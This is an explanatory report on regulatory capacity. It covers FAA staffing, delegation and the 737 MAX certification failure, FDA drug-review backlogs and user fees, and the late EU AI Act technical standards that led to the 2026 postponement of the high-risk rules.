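| End of fiscal year | Employees |
|---|---|
| 1927 | 234 |
| 1929 | 1,337 |
| 1938 | 2,938 |
| 1958 | 25,805 |
| 1959 | 33,755 |

These totals do not show how many inspectors there were, because they include the people who ran the airways. In 1931, a third of the employees were part-time caretakers. The 1959 figure also includes military staff on loan.

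### Who should investigate accidents

The Aeronautics Branch promoted aviation, regulated it and ran the navigation aids, so its accident investigators might have to blame their own colleagues. In 1935 an airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The official report mostly blamed the airline, but a congressional investigation found problems with the government's own procedures and navigation aids, according to the FAA's official history, *A Historical Perspective*. Members of Congress thought the regulator was too close to the companies to investigate accidents objectively.

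The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved aviation regulation out of the Commerce Department into an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority. A three-member Air Safety Board within the Authority investigated accidents and recommended changes. The Authority could also set fares and decide which routes each airline flew.

This arrangement lasted two years. In 1940 President Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board and divided the Authority in two. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, back in the Commerce Department, certified pilots and aircraft, enforced the rules and controlled traffic. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. Rulemaking and enforcement stayed in separate agencies for 18 years, until the 1958 Act gave both to the new Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967. That year the National Transportation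 Safety Board (NTSB) took over accident investigation, and in 1975 Congress made it fully independent. The FAA doesn't have to accept the NTSB's recommendations, but it has to respond to them publicly.

### Crowded airspace

In the early 1930s nobody controlled aircraft between airports. Controllers at Newark and Chicago handled 50 to 60 take-offs and landings an hour at peak, and near misses were common as aircraft converged in bad weather. The government had no money for a control system in 1935, so its head of aviation persuaded the airlines to build one and promised to take it over within 120 days. The airlines opened a centre at Newark on 1 December 1935, and the government took over that centre and two others, along with their 15 employees, seven months later (Kraus, *Celebrating 75 Years of Federal Air Traffic Control*).

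The controllers couldn't speak to pilots directly, so they telephoned an airline's dispatcher, who radioed the aircraft. They tracked flights by moving small wooden markers across a map every 15 minutes. The system was soon short of staff, and some controllers at Detroit worked split shifts that kept them at the station for 13 hours a day. Earl Ward, who supervised the centres, had warned in March 1936 that the absence of a major mid-air collision was "a matter of luck rather than forethought".

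Controllers began using radar routinely for arrivals and departures in 1952, but they still could not keep pilots flying by sight away from those flying on instruments. The United States had 65 mid-air collisions between 1950 and 1955, before the one over the Grand Canyon that led to the new agency. Lack of money was part of the problem. According to the FAA, annual appropriations fell from $187 million in 1950 to $116 million in 1954, while the number of airline passengers rose by more than 80%. By 1958 appropriations had risen to $406 million.

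The Federal Aviation Agency was able to open at the end of 1958, four months after Eisenhower signed the law creating it, because it inherited the old agency's staff and equipment. It took control of both civil and military traffic, but two airliners still collided over New York in December 1960, killing 134 people. During the 1960s the agency gradually put all high-altitude traffic under the direction of controllers, and in 1970 it began to do the same around the busiest airports. That was 44 years after the Air Commerce Act and 34 years after the government hired its first controllers.

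In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner still collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had data that would have revealed the danger, but it closed the helicopter route only after the accident.

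### How delegation works

*Delegation* means letting approved private persons or firms carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. US aviation regulators have relied on it from the start. In February 1927, before it had licensed any pilots, the Aeronautics Branch named 57 private doctors who could examine applicants. The FAA calls them its first designees. By October there were 188, nearly as many as the branch's whole staff in June. The doctors were already qualified and lived all over the country, so the branch didn't have to train doctors or open clinics.

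Approving an aircraft design is harder to delegate. A manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules the design has to meet and which tests or calculations will show that it does. The FAA then decides which results its own engineers will judge and which it will leave to designees, who may be consultants or the manufacturer's own employees. It is supposed to keep novel and dangerous features for its own engineers and delegate familiar work.

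The FAA appoints individual designees for particular fields, such as aircraft structures, based on their training and experience. A designee studies the drawings and test results and signs a form stating that this part of the design complies with the rules. The FAA can accept that signature without repeating the work. Its engineers review some of the findings, attend some of the tests and can restrict or end an appointment. The FAA itself issues the type certificate.

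GAO reported in 2004 that designees did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work. To do it all itself, the FAA would have needed many times more engineers, and it would have had to recruit most of them from the companies they would be checking. Designees also know the product better than a visiting official could. But an engineer who depends on a manufacturer for a salary may hesitate to delay its aircraft. As designees do more of the work, the FAA's own engineers also get less practice, and they may end up knowing too little about a design to recognise which parts the FAA shouldn't delegate.

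### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades the FAA had approved some organisations, as well as individuals, to act on its behalf, and rules adopted in 2005 combined and expanded these programmes. Boeing received approval under the new rules in 2009. It could now choose which of its employees acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 employees worked in this system, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people.

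The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing at first meant it to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface much further, even though it relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if the software misfired, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, although one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds in an early simulator test.

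Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system and didn't give the FAA's certification engineers a full account of the more powerful version, so they didn't fully understand the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It approved the aircraft in March 2017.

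In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

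Delegation only partly explains this failure. European regulators had also accepted the aircraft, and FAA engineers could have examined MCAS themselves if they had known what it could do. An international panel of regulators convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS and that its Boeing office had too few experienced engineers. But the FAA alone decided to leave the aircraft in service after a crash, when it already had its own estimate of the risk.

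### Reform and rebuilding

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that could affect safety in the way MCAS did. The FAA can't delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Since January 2022 it has also had to approve each person a company chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who pressure them can be fined.

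The FAA has since been tougher on Boeing's designs. At the end of 2025 it still hadn't certified two more versions of the 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, years after Boeing had hoped to deliver them. Its supervision of Boeing's factories improved less. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't refitted four bolts. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision, and criticised the FAA for failing to make the company correct repeated problems with its manufacturing records.

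After the blowout, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX and put more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume giving final safety approval to some new aircraft, in alternate weeks, partly so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching production. But the FAA lost more safety inspectors than it hired in fiscal year 2025. Five years after the reform law, it had more power over its designees but had made much less progress in rebuilding its own workforce.

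### How much safer the regulator made flying

The rate of fatal airline accidents has fallen enormously since the late 1920s. Aeronautics Branch figures for late 1929, published in Time magazine, imply about one fatal accident per million miles of scheduled flying. In the first half of 1932, airlines had one accident that killed passengers per 4.1 million miles, according to *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933). The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* gives one fatal accident per 66 million miles in 1960 and one per 4.9 billion miles from 2006 to 2010. The sources don't count exactly the same flights or accidents, but that can't explain a difference of this size.

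Rates per mile exaggerate the improvement, because most crashes happen during take-off or landing and flights have become longer. The table averages the yearly rates per departure for scheduled airlines in the Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003).

| Period | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|
| 1948–1952 | 2.9 |
| 1954–1958, before the new agency | 1.6 |
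| 1959–1963, its first five years | 1.9 |
| 1966–1970 | 1.3 |
| 1976–1980 | 0.6 |
| 1986–1990 | 0.6 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.3 |

The rate rose slightly soon after 1958, which suggests that the new law did not make flying safer at once. Time (1960) reported that passenger and crew deaths per mile on scheduled flights nearly doubled in 1959, the agency's first full year. The 1938 Act looks better, since 1939 was a record year for safety, with nine passenger deaths. But Time (1940) also noted that 1936 and 1937 had been far worse than 1933, and airlines flew so little then that one more crash could change a whole year's result.

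The economist Ian Savage links the large safety gains of the 1960s to jet aircraft and better air traffic control. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999), he finds that accident rates levelled off after 1980, mainly because safety technology had stopped changing much. Small commuter airlines are the closest thing to a test of whether regulation improved safety. In the late 1970s they were at least six times as dangerous as the large jet airlines. Their accident rate fell sharply after the FAA imposed stricter rules on pilots, maintenance and equipment in 1978, but Savage attributes the fall mainly to the airlines replacing piston aircraft with larger turboprops at the same time.

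Flying has also become safer in countries that the FAA doesn't regulate. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) describes research by Arnold Barnett of MIT, who found that even today's riskier regions have lower death rates than the leading aviation countries had a few decades ago. This suggests that better aircraft and shared practices matter a great deal. American regulators may still have contributed a lot, since airlines everywhere fly aircraft that the FAA has certified.

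The effects of technology and regulation are also hard to separate because the regulator often decides how quickly airlines adopt a new device. In 1974 the FAA ordered large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. In 1986 a small aircraft strayed into controlled airspace near Los Angeles and hit an airliner, killing 82 people. Congress then required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of an impending midair collision, and the FAA gave airlines until the end of 1993 to install it. Engineers invented both devices, but without the rules some airlines would probably have waited years to buy them.

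The fatal accident rate has fallen again since 2001, to about a fifth of its average for 1983 to 2000, according to AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020). From the late 1990s the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions did much of the safety work together, studying accident data and agreeing on changes, many of them voluntary.

The FAA and its predecessors deserve the most credit for air traffic control, which they ran themselves, and for making every airline adopt what the best ones already used. They deserve less credit for reliable jet engines, which manufacturers had strong commercial reasons to develop. Nobody can calculate the regulators' share of the credit, because no comparable country developed a large airline industry without a regulator.

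## Keeping up with the caseload: drug review at the FDA

The FDA had its own staff review new drugs, whereas the FAA coped with a growing industry by letting manufacturers' engineers do most of the checking. A drug firm's wait therefore depended on how many reviewers the FDA had and how much work each application took. Congress greatly increased that work in 1962 but did not find a reliable way to pay for it until 1992.

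### What changed in 1962

Under the 1938 Act, a firm's application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period, to at most 180 days. The agency could not refuse a drug for being ineffective. When the firm Hynson, Westcott & Dunning applied to sell Lutrexin for premature labour and threatened miscarriage, the FDA told it that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims, but then let the application take effect. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the episode in a 1973 case about the drug.

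The 1962 amendments reversed this default by requiring the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the firm a hearing on the application's faults, and could take longer only if the firm agreed. When reviewers fell behind, drugs they hadn't examined could no longer go on sale and put patients at risk, but the delay now hurt the firm and any patients the drug would have helped.

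Firms also had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Under the FDA's rules, a study needed a written plan, a sound way of choosing patients, steps to reduce bias, a comparison group and suitable statistics. Isolated case reports did not count. A physician then examined the clinical results, a pharmacologist the animal tests and a chemist the manufacturing, sometimes with help from a statistician or other specialists. The agency also had to oversee tests of new drugs on people before firms applied to sell them. It had reviewed more than 13,500 requests to run such tests since 1962, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980).

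The Supreme Court put a typical application at about 30 volumes, a stack 10 to 12 feet high, and the largest at 400 volumes. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA let 9,457 applications take effect, or nearly 400 a year. From 1962 to 1978 it approved 1,000, or about 60 a year. The rate probably fell partly because firms abandoned drugs they could not prove effective, so the fall overstates the growth in work per drug.

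### The review of older drugs

The amendments also required the FDA to judge whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone worked. About 4,000 were still on sale, and their makers claimed some 16,500 uses. Congress gave the makers two years to collect evidence. In 1964 the FDA ordered them to report on their drugs, but instead of complying, the industry challenged the order in court.

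In July 1966 the FDA, under a new commissioner, James Goddard, hired the National Academy of Sciences to do the scientific part of the drug review. The academy recruited panels of outside experts in fields such as pain relief, heart disease and dentistry (National Research Council, *Drug Efficacy Study*, 1969). The panels judged each claimed use of a drug separately, which meant tens of thousands of decisions (National Academy of Sciences, *Organized Collections*). They delivered their first reports in October 1967 and the last of 2,824 in April 1969, less than three years after the academy signed the contract. They found no substantial evidence for 70% of the claims, and judged only 434 drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

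The FDA took much longer to act on the reports. Its staff evaluated each one again before publishing it, and a firm whose drug received a poor rating could keep selling it for up to a year while looking for better evidence. In September 1970 the commissioner expected to publish every report by July 1971, but in February 1972 the FDA still had not finished evaluating 814, including 327 it had sent back to the academy for another look. The American Public Health Association had sued by then. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the FDA's procedures had extended drug makers' two-year grace period far beyond what Congress intended, and decided to set the agency a deadline.

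The FDA also had to offer a hearing before it withdrew a drug. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* mentions a possible 1,000 to 3,500 hearings, each probably lasting weeks. In 1973 the court let the FDA refuse a hearing to firms that could not point to any properly controlled evidence. It also let the agency apply a ruling on one drug to all its copies, provided their makers had a chance to respond. Each drug with an application had about five copies or near-copies.

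The review still isn't finished. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five open proceedings, and firms may keep selling the drugs involved. In May 2026 the agency closed another proceeding, on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen. It had offered the makers a hearing in April 2003. By late August it had postponed the decision's effective date twice, according to ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026). The outside experts had finished the scientific stage in under three years, but only the FDA could make the legal decisions, and the last of these have taken more than 63 years.

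### How a backlog grows

The average wait for a decision is roughly the number of pending applications divided by the number of decisions a year. With 200 pending and 100 decisions a year, a new application waits two years. This holds if the agency takes cases in order and works at a steady pace.

Suppose an agency has 50 applications pending and can decide 100 a year. For five years it receives 120 a year. Then it expands and decides 140 a year, but still receives 120.

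| End of year | Decisions that year | Pending | Wait for a new application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 6 months |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 8 months |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 13 months |
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 18 months |
| 7 | 140 | 110 | 9 months |
| 9 | 140 | 70 | 6 months |

Submissions exceeded capacity by only a fifth, but the wait tripled in five years. The agency then had to make 40% more decisions a year for four years to bring the wait back to six months. If it had expanded just enough to match submissions, the backlog would have stayed at 150 and the wait at 15 months for as long as submissions held steady.

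Training slows the recovery. If the extra reviewers need two years to qualify, the backlog reaches 190 before they can help. After deciding to expand, the agency then takes eight years instead of four to return to a six-month wait. Each year of delay in expanding adds two years to the recovery, because the agency also has to clear the backlog that builds up in the meantime.

When the number of reviewers is fixed, giving urgent applications priority shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for others. The FDA's average approval time for important drugs fell from 24 months for those approved in 1977 to 20 months for those approved in 1978. For other drugs, the average rose from 27 months to 36. One year's figures are weak evidence, but they are consistent with this effect.

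### Approval times before user fees

For its 1980 report, GAO followed all 132 applications that firms submitted in 1975. The FDA approved one of them within six months. For 86, the FDA took more than six months to finish a first review and tell the firm what was wrong, and it sent 129 back for more information at least once. By the end of May 1979 it had approved 69. Those approvals took an average of 20 months, about 17 of which were the FDA's own time.

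If every application had taken 17 months of the FDA's time, and firms had submitted the same number each year, the agency would have had nearly 190 pending at any time. To meet the six-month limit, it could have had no more than about 66. The true position may have been worse, since the average left out every application still unapproved after more than three years. GAO found that the 80 applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 1978 had taken 34 months on average.

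Other countries were usually faster. GAO compared approval times for 14 important drugs and found that Britain had taken an average of five months, Switzerland 12 and the United States 23. Of the five foreign countries in the comparison, only Sweden was slower than the United States. The FDA's parent department objected that GAO's choice of drugs favoured countries that had approved them first.

A shortage of staff explains only part of this. Firms complained that the FDA's guidelines were vague and that different reviewers wanted different things, which one industry official described as "the target moving faster than the bullet". In 17 of the 45 cases that GAO examined closely, the reviewer changed partway through, and firms said that the new reviewers re-examined everything. Nearly half the reviewers GAO interviewed waited until their colleagues had also finished before telling a firm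 about any faults. The chemistry review took about nine months longer than the medical and pharmacological reviews, largely because it depended on factory inspections and laboratory tests, so hiring more physicians would not have shortened it.

Olson (2002) puts the average drug review time for 1980 to 1992 at about two and a half years. By then AIDS activists had joined drug companies and other patient groups in demanding faster decisions.

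### User fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay the FDA to review their products. According to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade group, the industry supported the fees on condition that they were reasonable, that the FDA spent them only on drug review, and that the agency committed to reform and specific targets. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs, those likely to improve on existing treatments. A decision could be a request for more evidence as well as an approval.

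The money roughly doubled the number of full-time-equivalent staff working on new drugs, from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. In fiscal year 2004, fees paid for $232 million of the $437 million that drug review cost. To keep fees from replacing tax money, Congress let the FDA collect them only if its ordinary funding, and the amount of that funding it spent on drug review, stayed above their 1997 levels after inflation.

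Approval times fell substantially, although the sources give different starting points. The table combines medians from the same FDA paper and FDA's *Median Approval Times* with GAO figures reported in HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002).

| Applications | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Over 20 months (1994) | Just over 11 months (1999) | FDA |
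| Standard | 22.1 months (1993) | 13.8 months (2003) | FDA |
| Standard | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) | HealthDay |
| Priority | 13.2 months (1993) | 6.4 months (2003) | FDA |
| Priority | 20 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) | HealthDay |

The improvement took several years to appear in the figures for all applications, partly because the FDA had old cases to finish. Congress had told it to clear an overdue backlog equal to more than six months of normal submissions while preparing to review new ones faster, according to BioCentury's *FDA claims success in speeding up approvals* (1994). Each old application the agency approved raised its average approval time. Early figures for new applications, by contrast, made approval look faster than it was. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Improves Drug Approval Times* reported an average of 13.5 months by 1995 for drugs under the fee programme,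 but the programme was so young that its slowest applications could not yet have reached approval.

The fees also explain only part of the faster approvals. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that the average approval time had already fallen from 33 months in 1987 to 19 in 1992. But GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) concluded that fee money had let the agency hire more reviewers and that patients got new drugs sooner as a result.

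The FDA therefore had a valid mandate for thirty years without enough staff to carry it out on time. By 1962 it had the power to keep a drug off the market, a clear standard of proof and a legal time limit of six months. The median time for priority drugs reached that limit in fiscal year 1999, 37 years after Congress set it, and the target for ordinary drugs was still longer. The shortage probably lasted so long because few people noticed the harm it did. Unsafe drugs make the news, but most patients never learn that a useful drug is waiting for approval, although people with AIDS did know and organised.

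### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline may lead reviewers to approve a drug before they have resolved their doubts about it. To test this, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that approvals had bunched in the last weeks before deadlines since the fee law took effect, and that drugs approved in those weeks were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label.

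The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter acknowledged them and published corrected figures, but said that the FDA's own records also had errors and that his conclusion still stood, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare reported that in the corrected data, which covered 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). At the lower rate, the deadline group would have had about four such drugs, so the finding depends on roughly nine additional drugs with severe safety problems.

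Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis in 2012, which FDA economists also disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Confounding is a serious problem here because a drug that raises difficult safety questions may both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and have safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. Comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after it would help separate the effect of rushing from the effect of difficult cases, since both groups should include such cases.

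Slow reviews missed many dangers too. GAO's *FDA Drug Review* (1990) found that 51.5% of the 198 drugs the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985 proved to have serious risks after approval. The FDA still thought the benefits outweighed the risks for all but six of those drugs. GAO counted a much wider range of problems than Carpenter's group did, so the two rates aren't comparable. Carpenter's result is plausible but rests on few drugs. It is a good reason to let reviewers extend a deadline when a safety question is still open, but a weak reason to return to reviews without deadlines.

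### Industry money and independence

The way companies pay user fees gives FDA reviewers little reason to try to please them, though critics of the fees worry about this. A firm owes the application fee when it files, whatever the FDA decides, and about a quarter of applications in the mid-2000s carried no fee. A bank collected the money, and reviewers generally didn't know how much a company had paid. The FDA also reported that the share of applications it approved at the first attempt had not risen since the fees began. This is mildly reassuring, but the agency published it to inform a debate over renewing the fees, and the figures for priority drugs covered only 8 to 18 applications a year.

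Companies have more influence over the FDA's priorities. The agency negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal of the law, and it may spend the fees only on activities the law allows. Under the 2002 version, the fees could fund safety monitoring only for a drug's first two or three years on sale. The FDA had to pay for most of its other work from ordinary funding, which was flat or shrinking, while the number of serious adverse reactions that firms reported each year rose almost ninefold between 1992 and 2004. After several drugs were taken off the market, GAO (2002) noted concerns that the emphasis on speed had compromised safety. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* says there is little empirical evidence that the FDA is either too slow or too fast, partly because the benefits and drawbacks of speed are hard to measure.

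Congress has renewed the law six times, and the current version expires at the end of September 2027. If Congress did not renew it by then, the FDA would lose its power to collect the fees, which by the mid-2000s already paid for more than half of the staff who reviewed new drugs.

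## Writing the technical standards that rules depend on

When Congress required "substantial evidence" that drugs work, the FDA could write its own rules on what counted as a proper study. The European Union leaves much of this work to private standards bodies. Its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, to be accurate and robust, but committees of outside experts write the technical details. The standards were so late that in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules, less than a month before the first were due to apply.

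### From a legal word to a test

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To show that the software is accurate, the company must decide what counts as a right answer, whose applications to test it on and how many errors are acceptable. To show that it is robust, the company must choose which disturbances to try, such as a CV with an unusual layout or an applicant who hides keywords in the file. Two honest engineers or inspectors could choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

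A technical standard settles such choices in advance. Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the details to standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Engineers can then update a standard without asking legislators to amend the law.

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Nobody has to use it, but a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that its product breaks the law. Without a standard, a company has to make its own case that it complies, which is more complex and expensive. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has requested AI standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

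### The route to the Official Journal

The Commission begins by formally requesting standards and identifying the legal requirements they should cover. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text in working groups. Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft or vote.

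Once a working group finishes a draft, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, in which they vote and anyone affected can comment. The working group revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on it. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard and offer it to the Commission for citation.

The Commission assesses the standard against a checklist agreed with the standards bodies. For example, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

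In a June 2025 evaluation, the European Commission found that this process takes six years on average, including three for drafting and building consensus. The two bodies, jointly known as CEN-CENELEC, put the time from publication to citation at 1.2 years, with 0.3 years for them to offer a standard and 0.9 years for the Commission to cite it. They now offer each standard as soon as they publish it instead of in quarterly batches, and the Commission's part fell to 0.7 years in 2026.

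### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission issued its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and wanted them by April 2025. That gave the committee 23 months, whereas the average harmonised standard takes almost five years to reach publication.

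In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. The committee missed the April deadline. In June the Commission revised its request and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

The standards bodies then took exceptional measures. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the committee had dealt with the comments on the requested standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two more measures from October. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of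 the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip the formal vote if the result of its public enquiry was positive, and the committee would then deal with the comments in the next edition. The standards bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

This shortcut saves a vote and a round of revision, but companies may have to work from a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

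EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems. It still went through a formal vote.

| Step for EN 18286 | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the Commission's request | 30 October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry | 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Comment resolution and formal vote | 11 June 2026 | Over 4 months |
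| Adoption by CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 | 1 month |
| Commission assessment and citation | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the last two dates. The whole process took almost 41 months, more than two-thirds of which was spent on drafting.

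The rest of the requested standards were still in development in late October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November. If the draft's remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, the Commission will cite it in about August 2027. In early December, the target of having the full set by the end of 2026 looked impossible to meet.

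### The postponement

On 7 May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the postponement that the Commission had proposed the previous November. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July, made the new dates law. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

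| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) points out that the EU was also under considerable geopolitical pressure to regulate technology companies less. Late standards may therefore have been both a real reason for delaying the rules and a convenient one.

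### Why drafting took so long

The experts began work before the AI Act was final. The Commission sent its request almost 14 months before the EU published the Act, while legislators were still changing the text. It did not revise the request to match the final Act until June 2025, about two months before the second deadline. Starting early was reasonable because the committee could work on subjects that were unlikely to change, but the schedule left little time for redrafting.

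The science was also immature. Standards committees usually write down what good engineers already do, but Adam Leon Smith, who follows the committee's work, points out that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way of meeting the Act's quality management requirement, because its aim and concept of risk were different. Quality management still came first, probably because companies in other industries have used quality management standards for decades, while a standard for robustness needs tests that researchers are still developing.

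Consensus takes longer when more parties have to agree, and Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. In a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, nevertheless complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it didn't know either. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Wide participation probably slowed the committee, but without it the largest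 companies would have had more say over rules that bind them.

CEN and CENELEC do not employ the experts, so the committee cannot order anyone to work on a draft full-time. Most experts are funded by an employer or a grant, or work unpaid. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, has paid more than 900 standards experts in various fields just over €7 million in total, or roughly €8,000 each. The freeze on new projects suggests that the committee was short of experts' time.

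Industry also blames the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024) of tight timelines, detailed work programmes and refusals to accept standards that met the Commission's request. The Commission has a legal reason to be strict, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission's final review of EN 18286 took only three months, which explains little of the delay. Its demands may also have slowed the drafting, but we can't tell from the dates by how much.

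Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. The original deadline was unrealistic in any case. The first AI standard took almost 41 months, much less than the six-year average, but the harder ones may not be much faster than average.

### How other product laws compare

Late standards are common in the EU. Smith notes that manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan to pay an outside body to assess their products. The Commission had already postponed those duties by a year, to August 2025. Standards for established technologies can also be late. The revision of the European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

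The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, came faster. The Commission requested standards in February 2025, and the standards bodies published the first on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with nearly 38 from the AI request to the adoption of EN 18286. The experts had a final law to work from and decades of security engineering practice to draw on. But the first standard contains only general principles, and more than 30 others are still being developed, including the detailed ones for particular products.

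### A code of practice as a substitute

Legislators added general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to the AI Act late in the negotiations. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Companies can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the EU's AI Office in a little over nine months, from the end of September 2024 to July 2025. The experts missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 but finished before the duties for these models took effect that August.

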